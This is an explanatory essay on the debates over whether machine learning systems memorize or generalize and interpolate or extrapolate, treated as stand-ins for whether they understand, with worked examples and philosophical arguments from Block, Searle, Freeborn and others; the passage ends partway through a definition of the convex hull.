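# Memorization or generalization, interpolation or extrapolation: two debates that stand in for whether machine learning systems understand

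## The two debates and why people hold them

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples, without a programmer writing down every rule. Such systems now predict the shapes of proteins, sort medical images and answer questions in conversation. People disagree about whether the systems understand any of this, and much of the disagreement concerns two narrower questions. The first is whether a system generalizes, succeeding on examples that were not in its training data, or only memorizes the ones that were. The second is whether it extrapolates, giving right answers for inputs outside the range of its training data, or only interpolates, filling in answers inside that range.

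### How a model is trained and tested

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The input might be a photograph, represented as a list of brightness values, and the output a judgment about whether it shows a cat. The output depends on adjustable numbers inside the function, called parameters. A toy model has a few hundred parameters, and a large one has billions. Training usually begins with parameter values that give useless answers. The training program runs the function on an example whose right answer it already has, measures the error, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next example. For a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the examples are passages of text, largely from the web, and the basic task is to predict the next word.

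The examples used to make these adjustments are the training data. A good score on them proves little, because the developer already had those answers. So developers hold back other examples, the test data, and check the finished model on those.

Developers usually make the two sets by splitting one collection at random. Both sets then come from the training distribution, which is the source of the examples together with the probability of drawing each one. In that case, a good test score shows that the model generalizes to new examples from the training distribution. It doesn't show how the model will do on examples from elsewhere, which researchers call out-of-distribution. A model that reads X-rays from one hospital very well may or may not do well on those from another hospital with older machines.

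### A falling stone

Without air resistance, a stone dropped near the Earth's surface falls 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds. Suppose a learner receives the distances for *t* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 4.9, 19.6, 44.1 and 78.4 metres, and the training distribution is uniform over all times from 1 to 4 seconds.

The crudest way to fit these data is to store the four pairs in a table and look them up. This is pure memorization, and the table has no entry for 2.5 seconds. A less crude way is to join neighbouring points with straight lines. At 2.5 seconds the line gives 31.85 metres, but the stone has fallen 30.6, so the error is 4 per cent. Since 2.5 is a new example from the training distribution, the straight lines generalize if an error of 4 per cent is acceptable. Extending the last line to 8 seconds, however, gives 215.6 metres, nearly a third short of the true 313.6, while the formula is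 right at both times.

| Method | *t* = 3 (in the training data) | *t* = 2.5 (new, inside the range) | *t* = 8 (new, outside the range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | 44.1 | no answer | no answer |
| Straight lines | 44.1 | 31.85 | 215.6 |
| Formula | 44.1 | 30.6 | 313.6 |

"Inside the range" here means between the earliest and the latest training time. The range is easy to define when the input is one number. It is harder to define when the input is thousands of numbers, and the same model can be interpolating under one definition and extrapolating under another.

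So a system can generalize without extrapolating, which makes the two questions distinct. A model that does more than look up stored answers can still be far off at 8 seconds, so a large error there doesn't show that it looked up its answer at 2.5 seconds. All three methods score perfectly on the training data, so those scores can't distinguish them.

More data reduces interpolation error much more than extrapolation error. Between two training points a second apart, the straight lines are never wrong by more than about 1.2 metres. Beyond the last point they fall short by 4.9(*t* − 3)(*t* − 4) metres, which grows without limit. If the learner instead gets a measurement every tenth of a second from 1 to 4, the largest error inside the range drops a hundredfold, to just over a centimetre, but the error at 8 seconds only falls from 98 metres to about 80. *Accelerating scientific discovery with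 the common task framework* (2025), a paper on machine learning in the sciences, summarizes the difference as "interpolation is easy, extrapolation is hard." It says that the great successes in speech recognition and computer vision came where people could collect enough data to turn the problem into interpolation, and that data are too scarce for this in much of science and engineering.

The straight lines are closer to real practice than they may look. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that the most common kind of neural network computes a surface made of flat pieces joined at their edges. (A neural network is a model whose parameters sit in successive layers, each working on the output of the one before; deep learning uses networks with many layers.) He trained a small one, with 697 parameters, on 262,144 points from an artificial landscape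 with a peak and a crater, and it reproduced the landscape as small flat pieces. A network like this with time as its only input has finitely many pieces, so after its last bend it follows a straight line forever, and its predictions must eventually diverge from the falling stone's path. This argument doesn't rule out a network that is accurate well past 4 seconds.

### Stand-ins for the question of understanding

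Freeborn, a philosopher, thinks that people care so much about the two debates because of a third, over whether machine learning systems understand. "Understanding" is rarely defined precisely enough to argue about, and machine learning researchers often avoid the word as too vague, so they have turned to questions that are easier to test. Freeborn calls the resulting debates "proxy battles" because they stand in for a question that is harder to answer directly, and he reads both as attempts to make parts of that question testable. He also holds that the two debates matter in their own right, and that the lack of common, clearly understood terms has confused them.

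The stone shows why the substitution is attractive. Most people would credit a student who has the formula with some grasp of falling bodies and would not credit a student who has the table. Asking about 2.5 seconds catches the table. Asking about 8 seconds catches the straight lines as well. Neither test requires anyone to say first what understanding is. (What each of them is entitled to show about it depends on the account of understanding one adopts.)

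People can argue either side because the best models beat humans at some hard tasks but fail at others that humans find easy. Freeborn describes one observer who cannot explain the successes without real understanding, and another who cannot reconcile the failures with any understanding at all. Even computer scientists struggle to explain why some models do exceptionally well on new data, as Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on what AI can contribute to knowledge. His opening example is AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, a high fraction of them very accurately. He suggests only that one could "perhaps" credit it with an understanding of protein folding.

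### Parrots and blurry JPEGs

The sceptics' most famous slogan comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues called a language model "a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They described it as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine and without any reference to meaning. They gave two reasons for denying that such models understand language. The first was experimental evidence. Language models had done very well on comprehension tests, but other researchers had altered the test items to remove accidental cues and shown that the models relied on those cues. The second reason was one of principle. They argued that language pairs form with meaning and the training data contain only form, so a model has no access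 to the meaning. No test score could answer this second argument, so it doesn't fit well into either debate.

The other slogan is the title of a *New Yorker* essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023). A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail. A program can restore a missing pixel by averaging the pixels on either side, which is interpolation in the plainest sense. Chiang, a science fiction writer, proposed that ChatGPT does the same with text. When asked to describe losing a sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence, he suggested, it produces what would lie between the two. He thought the blur misleads people, because rewording its sources makes ChatGPT look like a student who has learned the material, while exact quotations would make it look like a search engine.

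Chiang's best example is arithmetic. To compress a file of a million sums as far as possible, one would work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could then do every other sum too. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, had not worked out those principles. It was nearly always right when adding or subtracting two-digit numbers but was right only about ten per cent of the time with five-digit numbers, apparently because it did not carry the 1. Yet it was not reciting, since few web pages contain "245 + 821". GPT-3 was like the straight lines, which do more than the table but less than the formula. It is an old model, and its sums are no guide to what current ones can do, but the case shows that a system can do more than memorize without having learned the rule.

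The usual reply to the slogans is that they may be fair descriptions but still mislead through the word "just". Language models do learn statistical patterns in text and store some of it. Saying they "just" do this adds, without argument, that they never infer a general rule, that they will fail on unfamiliar problems, and that future versions will have the same limits. These claims about ability could be true of one model and false of the next, and only evidence about the model in question can decide them. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a 2026 overview by a machine learning researcher, accepts the observations behind the metaphors, such as models giving the answer to a well-known brainteaser when presented with a simplified version. It argues, however, that storing some examples does not prevent a system from learning what the rest have in common. Children, for example,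 memorize multiplication tables and also learn to multiply.

The JPEG comparison is also factually wrong on one point. Chiang wrote that anyone looking for an exact sequence would never find one, only an approximation. But language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, so in that respect they keep more than a blurry copy would.

### What depends on the answers

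Exact copies are a practical problem whatever one thinks about understanding. Training data scraped from the web include names, addresses and other personal details, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite work that extracted such information from a language model and found larger models more vulnerable than smaller ones. They add that the problem remains even if the details were already public, because the model gives people one more way to find them. Exact copies also raise a copyright issue, since a model that prints a stored passage has copied it in a way that a model restating the facts has not. Chiang remarked that such rewording might help content mills avoid infringement. Freeborn describes verbatim recall as a vanishingly rare part of what models produce, which is relevant to what kind of system a model is, but a person whose address is reproduced can still be harmed.

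Memorization can also inflate test scores. If the only question on the falling-stones test is the one about 3 seconds, the stored table gets full marks. The same thing happens on a larger scale when questions or answers from a published test end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a paper on this problem, warns that evaluations that do not separate memorization from generalization can overstate what a system can safely do once people rely on it. A hospital or law firm choosing a model has reason to care about this even if it has no view on whether machines understand.

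The immediate worry about extrapolation is reliability, because the conditions in which people use a system drift away from those in which its developers trained it. Freeborn warns that models that predict well only within the narrow range of their training data may fail catastrophically in new settings. The straight lines would fail without any outward sign, because they output 215.6 metres in the same way as they output 31.85.

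The larger question in these debates is whether AI can do new science, since a new theory has to cover more than the observations scientists already have. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses Einstein's general relativity as the test case. Newton's theory of gravity fitted the measurements very well, with one known anomaly, a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein therefore had almost no data from which to infer a better law, and he had to leap to new axioms before he could deduce anything from them. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, grants that language models are good at finding patterns and are rapidly mastering deduction, but argues that their structure prevents them from making this leap. The sociologist of science Collins sees a different limit in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that in a closed space, with clean data or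 fixed rules, computers can find what humans have not found and even what they could not find. But he argues that frontier science also requires a community that invents new language for problems nobody foresaw.

Recent results do not settle the dispute between these sceptics and their opponents. Beisbart's examples include OpenAI's claim in 2026 that a system of 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can break down. He adds that disputes about the discovery remain. Even if the proof stands, Collins can count it as work in a closed space, because mathematics has fixed rules. A new physical theory would be harder to reconcile with his position, and here researchers have begun to experiment. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on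 what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang 张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, describes some first attempts. One independent researcher trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it phenomena that physicists of the time could already observe. It once described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed. The model was trained on so little text that its results are weak evidence about much larger models. Another team set its cutoff at 1930 and found that its model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Historical archives contain some inaccurate dates, and digitisation introduces more errors, so later knowledge can get into the training text, and researchers have to rule this out before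 they can credit such a model with a discovery.

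## What each question is supposed to show about understanding

People who agree on every test score can still disagree about which system understands more. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP has a table of observed falls and returns the entry for that time. EQUATION computes the distance from a Newtonian formula. On one test, LOOK-UP is right on 83 per cent of the inputs and EQUATION on 76 per cent, because the formula ignores the air resistance that affected the observed falls.

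Dr Benchmark, one of two scientists in the example, thinks that LOOK-UP may have the deeper understanding of falling objects, because performance on the test is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode thinks that the score is only indirect evidence, and that EQUATION understands more because its internal structure captures something about the process that generates the data. So they disagree about what understanding is, rather than about what counts as evidence for it. Examiners normally treat a law student's bar exam mark as evidence of wider knowledge and ability, which in people tend to go with a good mark. Whether the same is true of machines is a separate question.

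### What understanding could consist in

Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP does not. Anyone who holds such an account has to say which internal properties count and how to detect them, and at present researchers often infer them from the system's outputs. A system might also have the right structure but fail to use it. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but the person regularly misapplied it, most people would hesitate to say that the person understood it.

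Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, develop a model-based account in which understanding is a grasp of connections. They distinguish three levels: connecting different descriptions of one thing, connecting different things through facts, and connecting many facts through a principle. A model reaches the highest level when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact mechanism that links them. On this account, the question about memorization is about a model's internals, and test scores are indirect evidence of them.

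On an ability-based account, understanding is what a system can do: predict, solve problems, or say what would have happened if things had been different. One source of this idea is Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is its use, which others extended to say that understanding a word is being able to use it. An ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP. A test of generalization, with times that aren't in the table, can lead Dr Benchmark to the same verdict as Dr Decode, though for different reasons. But it is hard to infer an ability from a finite list of answers. EQUATION's success in a vacuum might show an understanding of falling objects, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Chen and colleagues see this difficulty as one reason researchers look inside systems.

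Some philosophers would also require a system to have the right kind of history. On this view, an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949" is classifying strawberries because the people who labelled its training images were looking at strawberries. LOOK-UP meets this standard fairly well because its entries come from real falls, though its understanding might be very narrow. Other philosophers would require experience. On their view, a thirteen-year-old may use the word "love" correctly but lack the experience needed to know what love is. Neither proxy directly measures whether a system meets these requirements. For example, two systems with different histories could be identical inside and so give the same answer to every question.

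### The argument behind each proxy

Freeborn reconstructs the reasoning behind both proxies, each of which starts from something one would expect of a system that understands. The training data are one of many samples that the same source could have produced. A pupil who understands long division would understand it just as well if the textbook had contained different exercises, whereas a pupil who has only stored the answers could not do the exercises in another edition. Memorization therefore counts against understanding, and success on new examples from the training distribution counts in favour of it, because stored answers don't help with those.

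The argument about extrapolation depends on the difference between a local fit, like the straight lines in the falling-stone example, and the structure behind the data. That structure usually extends beyond the observations, so a system that has learned it should sometimes predict correctly beyond them too. In Freeborn's example, Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars or Venus would be by interpolating between his measurements of their positions. Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Freeborn credits Brahe with a very limited understanding of the orbits, Kepler with a greater one, and Newton with a greater one still, because Newton derived the ellipses from a law of force.

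According to both arguments, a system that understands should do well. People who use the proxies usually want to infer understanding from success, which is justified only if nothing but understanding could have produced that success.

### A machine that looks up its conversation

The classic argument that a machine could give sensible replies without intelligence comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued against defining intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason, as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

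Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers goes through them and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might imagine what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores these strings. When someone types sentence A, it finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and prints the fourth sentence. It can continue for an hour, whatever the person types. Block judged that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster"; if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought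 of it.

His supporting example is a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, the brilliant play is no evidence of Jones's own intelligence. The conversation machine also repeats what other people worked out, except that they did their thinking before the questions were asked.

The machine is a pure memorizer, but no hour-long test of unseen examples can reveal this, because its store already contains every question a tester could invent, including questions nobody has ever asked. Testing extrapolation wouldn't reveal it either, since only a longer conversation would go outside the range of its data. So if Block is right, even answering every possible question correctly is not sufficient for understanding.

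One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block put the number of possible hour-long conversations at about 10<sup>1500</sup>, more than the number of particles in the universe, but replied that this made no difference. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample can refute that kind of claim. Whether the machine could be built does matter for a claim about what counts as evidence of intelligence. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain under the laws of physics. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so every extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If the machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, a region about 10<sup>−35</sup>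 metres across, it would run out of stored conversation after 27 seconds, allowing for the time signals take to cross the store. With a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre and a store a mile in radius, it would last less than six seconds.

A system that converses sensibly for an hour is therefore not a table of whole conversations, but it could still fall short of thinking. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models are not machines of Block's kind, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and have limited room for memorizing. They also consider a more sophisticated sceptic, who holds that the models interpolate between memorized examples. By interpolation they mean answering in regions that the training distribution supports well, where the inputs are sufficiently similar to the training examples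 under some appropriate measure. Shieber's calculation does not refute this view, because a system that blends stored examples needs far less storage than one that stores every reply.

### Freeborn's definition

Freeborn defines a system as having systematic understanding of a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions. The definition is meant to exclude lucky guesses and look-up tables without requiring anything like a human mind. It leaves out consciousness and causal explanation, and he doesn't offer it as an analysis of the everyday word "understanding". One of his examples is a physics student who wants to know how many nuclei remain in a decaying sample of barium.

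1. The system contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target. The student's model is an equation on which the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei left. Real decays happen at random, so the equation is an idealization, but it is accurate enough for the purpose.
2. The model systematically tracks the property without memorizing it. The equation follows the number of nuclei over time and is not a list of past counts.
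3. Bridge principles connect the model to the target. The student reads one symbol as laboratory time and another as the expected number of nuclei, and takes the decay constant from a measured half-life.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately. The student can work out that a quarter of the nuclei will remain after two half-lives.

In a neural network that sorts photographs, the bridge principles include the steps that turn a picture into numbers and the network's output back into a word such as "boat". Freeborn requires that these steps be fixed in advance and run automatically. Otherwise an observer could read the right answer into the output afterwards and credit the network with it. For a similar reason, the fourth condition requires that the system itself be able to use the information inside it. If researchers find that information with their own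 tools, they have evidence about the network's model, but that isn't enough to meet the condition. This requirement addresses the worry about idle structure and makes the definition a mixture of the model-based and ability-based accounts.

The second condition needs the most work, since someone has to say what it is to track a property without memorizing it. Freeborn starts from the idea that a real pattern allows a shorter description of the data than simply listing them:

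L(H) + L(D given H) < L(D)

L stands for length in bits, D for the data and H for a hypothesis about the data. The left side is the length of the hypothesis plus the length of whatever else is needed to recover the data from it, such as a list of exceptions. The right side is the length of a plain list of the data.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, half of boats and half of lorries. Take the photographs as given and count only the labels. Listing them takes one bit each, so L(D) is 1,000. One hypothesis is a rule about the shape of the vehicle, which takes 300 bits to write down and has no exceptions. Another is the rule "boat if there is water, otherwise lorry", which takes 50 bits but gets 20 photographs wrong, because some boats are on trailers and some lorries are on ferries. (The lengths of the rules are invented.) Stating the number of exceptions takes about 10 bits, and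 identifying which photographs they are takes another 138.

| Hypothesis | L(H) | L(D given H) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table of labels | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Shape rule | 300 | 10 | 310 |
| Water rule | 50 | 148 | 198 |

The table fails the inequality and both rules satisfy it. The table also grows with the data. For 2,000 photographs it needs 2,000 bits, while the shape rule still needs 300. Freeborn suggests this difference in growth as a practical sign of memorization. But the water rule, which isn't about boats or lorries, compresses the data best in the example.

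The water rule is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training distribution because of an accidental correlation and fails elsewhere. More data sometimes helps. With 2,000 photographs and 40 exceptions, the water rule takes 340 bits and the shape rule takes 311, so the shape rule becomes the better compression. But if every boat in the training data is on water and no lorry is near water, the water rule has no exceptions and stays shorter however many photographs the developer collects.

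For this reason Freeborn treats compression as necessary but not sufficient, and adds a test of stability. Let *ω* be a situation, *π* a change that affects only features irrelevant to the property, and *p̂*(*S*, *ω*) the system's prediction. Then a system that isn't just memorizing should satisfy

*p̂*(*S*, *ω*) ≈ *p̂*(*S*, *π*(*ω*))

for every situation in the intended domain and every change of that kind. Paste a lorry on to a picture of the sea, and the shape rule still gives "lorry" while the water rule switches to "boat". Passing is not enough either. A program that answers "boat" to everything is perfectly stable, so one has to check that the answers are right as well as constant.

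The tester also has to decide which features are irrelevant. Freeborn accepts that this decision depends on one's interests, but it matters more than he allows. He says a shortcut compresses noise rather than signal, where noise means the accidents of one dataset. But boats tend to be on water, so a second set of photographs from the same source would show the same correlation, and the water rule doesn't depend on the accidents of one sample. The tester rejects that rule by judging that a boat on a trailer is still a boat.

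### What the proxies can miss

The water rule shows that generalization is not sufficient for understanding. It would be right about 98 per cent of the time on new photographs from the training distribution, without having stored any photographs. Extrapolation, in the sense of success outside the training distribution, isn't sufficient either. If all the training photographs came from Norway and the test photographs show boats and lorries in Vietnam, the rule will probably still do well, because boats in Vietnam are usually on water too. Success in a new setting is good evidence against a shortcut only if the accidental correlation doesn't hold there.

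A system can also memorize something and still understand it, as children do with their multiplication tables. Noughts and crosses has fewer than six thousand possible positions, so a player could have met all of them in training, with none left to generalize to, and still understand the game. Even failing on new examples doesn't prove that a system lacks understanding. Millière and Buckner draw on the distinction in cognitive science between performance and competence. A system can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, and it can also pass for the wrong reasons.

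Freeborn's example of catching a ball suggests that understanding does not require extrapolation. People who catch well have a working sense of how balls move, even if they know no physics, and Freeborn counts this as understanding. They can cope with a throw that is a little faster or at a new angle, but he thinks they would probably miss on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong. A ball dropped from two metres takes about 0.6 seconds to land on Earth and 1.6 on the Moon, so someone who relied on Earth timing would close their hand nearly a second early. They trained only under Earth's gravity, and in that sense any other gravity is outside their training range.

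In the nearest experiment, described in *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017), astronauts on a space shuttle tried to catch a ball that approached at constant speed, as it does in weightlessness. They consistently began to move too early, as if the ball were going to accelerate. They still caught it, but the design of the task ensured that, so the catches don't count against Freeborn's guess. After 15 days in space, their movements were smoother but still started too soon. People on Earth who tried to hit balls falling at constant speed in virtual reality improved over the first five or six attempts, then levelled off below their normal standard.

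People's sense of how a ball falls is partly tied to the conditions in which they learned it. If understanding required success under any gravity, hardly anyone would understand how a thrown ball moves. Newton's laws work on the Moon but fail for a ball moving near the speed of light, so if understanding required unlimited extrapolation, even Newton wouldn't qualify. Extrapolation is therefore best treated as a measure of how far an understanding reaches. Someone who can catch a ball on Earth understands how balls move there but doesn't understand, in the same practical way, how the motion depends on gravity.

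### Whether behaviour could ever be enough

Some philosophers think that no behavioural proxy could be enough, however well designed. Block thinks so because of his machine. John Searle had a different reason. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions for answering Chinese messages. Searle argued that the person gives good answers but still understands no Chinese. A common reply is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole room does understand Chinese.

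Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls the corresponding view of language models "all syntax, no semantics", where syntax means the patterns in which word forms follow one another. He points out that this view also requires syntax to be "neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics", which he treats as an empirical claim that might be false. He then distinguishes two things a model might grasp. The first is how expressions relate to each other, for instance that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. He argues that anyone who denies that language models grasp this must hold that they memorized all their inferences, which he rejects because the models are too small for that and succeed on unseen data. The second is how words relate to the world. His evidence here is that models of different languages arrange their words so similarly that researchers can align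 the arrangements and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. This is good evidence of shared structure, but it compares representations only with other representations, so someone who thinks that meaning requires contact with the things themselves can accept all of it and still disagree.

Others, at the opposite extreme, think that understanding is nothing more than ability. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that if a Martian or a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could ascribe knowledge of the language to it "with as much right as to a human speaker", however different it was inside. Block agrees that it would be chauvinism to deny the Martians intelligence because they process information differently from us. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, looking up replies that somebody else thought of, is incompatible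 with intelligence, though many other kinds may be compatible with it.

Defenders of ability have attacked this claim in several ways. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Shieber argues that a conversational test can reveal whether a system meets the extra conditions that the critics demand. Another proposal defines intelligence as giving sensible replies without an explosive growth in the search for them. Block answers convincingly that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has already conceded his point.

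McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that nobody has to write the giant table by hand. If cognitive scientists one day produce a program that models a human mind, a second program could automatically convert it into a table of all its possible replies, much as ordinary software tools rewrite a program to make it run faster. If the original had mental states, it isn't obvious that the table lacks them, and no programmer thought of the puns. A defender of Block could answer that the thinking happened during the conversion and that the table only replays it. But McDermott's case also complicates the idea that memorization is a failure to compress. Although the table is unimaginably long, it can be described briefly as the original program plus the instruction to convert it. Whether it counts as compressed depends on whether one measures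 the table itself or its shortest description.

In practice the two sides may be closer than this suggests. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that ability-based tests already rely on assumptions about internal models. To test whether a system can handle unfamiliar cases, the tester has to specify which features are relevant and what should stay the same when the others change. For example, a tester who pastes a lorry onto an image of the sea and expects the answer "lorry" is assuming something about what a system must represent to know what a lorry is.

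## How the same words came to mean different things

To use either proxy, a tester has to decide what counts as memorizing or extrapolating, and researchers have decided this in incompatible ways. "Interpolation" causes the most confusion because it appears in both debates. It means fitting every training example exactly in the debate about memorization, but in the debate about extrapolation it describes where a new input lies relative to the training data.

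### One word in two debates

Each use seems to keep half of an older meaning. In numerical analysis, the study of methods for computing approximate answers, people interpolate by drawing a curve through given points and reading off values between them. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, notes that some writers still reserve the word for curves that pass through every point, and call a looser fit "regression". Learning theorists, who study mathematically when learning from data succeeds, kept the idea of passing through the points but dropped that of reading between them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, uses "interpolating" for algorithms that fit the training data perfectly. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, write of "interpolation—or more evocatively, memorization". The statistician Cosma Shalizi has an online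 notebook called *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), where he apologizes to readers looking for the curve-drawing sense.

The falling stone example shows that a prediction method can meet one definition of interpolation without meeting the other. The straight lines joining the four measurements pass through every one of them, so they interpolate in the learning theorists' sense, even when someone uses them to predict the distance at 8 seconds, which is extrapolation in the other sense. A single best-fitting straight line misses all four measurements by 4.9 metres, so it doesn't interpolate in the learning theorists' sense. But using it to predict the distance at 2.5 seconds is interpolation in the other sense, because 2.5 lies between the training times.

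"Neural networks interpolate" can therefore mean that they reach zero training error, which anyone can check, or that they can only handle questions close to those they were trained on, which is a criticism. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) seems to confuse the two. It says that deep learning researchers had until recently assumed that models do not extrapolate, and cites a 2021 work by Mikhail Belkin. Belkin's 2021 survey of the field has "through the prism of interpolation" in its title, but it uses "interpolation" to mean fitting the training data exactly. A network that does this may or may not extrapolate, so if the citation is to that survey, it doesn't support the claim.

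### Three ways to define memorization

Exact fitting is a poor definition of memorization when the data contain no noise, since the formula for the falling stone fits all four measurements exactly. The definition makes more sense when the data are noisy. Suppose each measurement is the true value plus a random error with variance *σ*². A curve through every measurement reproduces these errors, which no rule could have predicted. Shalizi calculates that if someone repeats the measurements at the same inputs, the curve's expected squared error is 2*σ*², compared with *σ*² for a forecaster who knew the true values. Half of the curve's error comes from noise in the new measurements and half from noise in the original ones.

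In work on copyright and privacy, memorization usually means that a model can reproduce a training passage word for word, or nearly so. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal article about copyright and generative AI, treats memorization as much narrower than learning. It argues that memorized passages stand out because most of what a useful model learns is something else.

Feldman's definition compares what happens with and without a single training example. For an example with input *x* and correct answer *y*, the leave-one-out score is

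P(answer to *x* is *y*, after training on all the data) − P(answer to *x* is *y*, after training on all the data except this example)

The probabilities come from the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Suppose a developer trains 100 networks on the photographs of boats and lorries, including one of a boat on a trailer, and 96 of the networks label that photograph correctly. She trains another 100 without it, and only 21 get it right. The photograph's score is 0.96 − 0.21 = 0.75. For an ordinary picture of a boat at sea, the counts might be 99 and 98, for a score of 0.01. The networks trained on both pictures fit them well, but only the first was memorized in Feldman's sense.

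The same model can count as memorizing under one of the three definitions but not under another. Feldman points out that memorization can occur without exact fitting, and cites an experiment in which researchers gave random labels to the photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. A standard network got 91 per cent of the training labels right, but only 0.1 per cent of new ones, the same as guessing. It had not fitted the data exactly, but its average leave-one-out score must have been about 0.91, because a network can't predict a random label better than chance unless it was trained on that label.

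A language model may be able to recite the opening of the Declaration of Independence word for word and still have a memorization score near zero, because the web has so many copies that leaving one out of the training data would make no difference. Conversely, a classifier may have a high score on the boat on the trailer without being able to draw it. Freeborn applies "memorization" to a whole system whose success depends on accidents of the particular sample it was trained on. Some researchers extend the term further, using "distributional memorization" for outputs that merely follow how often phrases occur together in a model's training data.

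### Generalization as a gap and as a success

In learning theory, generalization is often measured by the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new examples from the same distribution. Shalizi calls a version of this gap by its standard name, "optimism". For squared error with fixed inputs, optimism is twice the average covariance between the noise in each measurement and the model's fitted value at that point, so it measures how much the model fits the noise.

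A network can have a small gap between its accuracy on training examples and its accuracy on new ones even if it does badly on both. A program that answers "boat" to everything has almost no gap, because it is wrong about equally often on each. If one network gets 60 per cent of its training examples right and 59 per cent of new ones, and another gets 100 per cent and 90 per cent, the second has a larger gap, ten points rather than one, but is much better on new examples.

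Other researchers are interested only in success on a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) gives the example of a model that recognizes cows by their grassy backgrounds and fails when the cow is on a beach. The paper's aim is to minimize a model's error in the worst of a set of possible test settings. No model can do well in every conceivable setting, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

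The paper's method extrapolates from the training settings. If 80 per cent of cows stand on grass in one training set and 90 per cent in another, every mixture of the two has between 80 and 90 per cent. Going beyond that range in either direction gives settings with, say, 70 or 100 per cent, and the method looks for a model that would also work in those. Here "extrapolation" refers to the make-up of a whole dataset, even though each cow may still look familiar.

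An online discussion of why neural networks generalize shows what happens when people don't notice which sense is in play. One participant objected that networks generalize much less than people think. Among the evidence was a result that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can't learn to solve problems recursively, by reducing a problem to smaller versions of itself. Another replied that the original post was using the vocabulary of learning theory, which splits a model's error into three parts:

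- approximation error, when even the best parameter values can't compute the right function;
- optimization error, when training doesn't find the best values;
- generalization error, when the values that suit the training examples suit new ones less well.

Under this division, a transformer that can't do recursion has an approximation problem. It might fail just as badly on the training problems as on new ones, so there would be no gap between the two. The participants had never disagreed about what transformers can do. The first participant accepted that the failure at recursion was an approximation problem, wasn't sure what to do with the objection, and reposted it under a companion piece about approximation.

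### Inside and outside the training data

The most precise definition of "inside" uses the convex hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new input as interpolation if it lies within the convex hull of the training inputs or on its boundary, and as extrapolation otherwise. An input *x* is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the training inputs:

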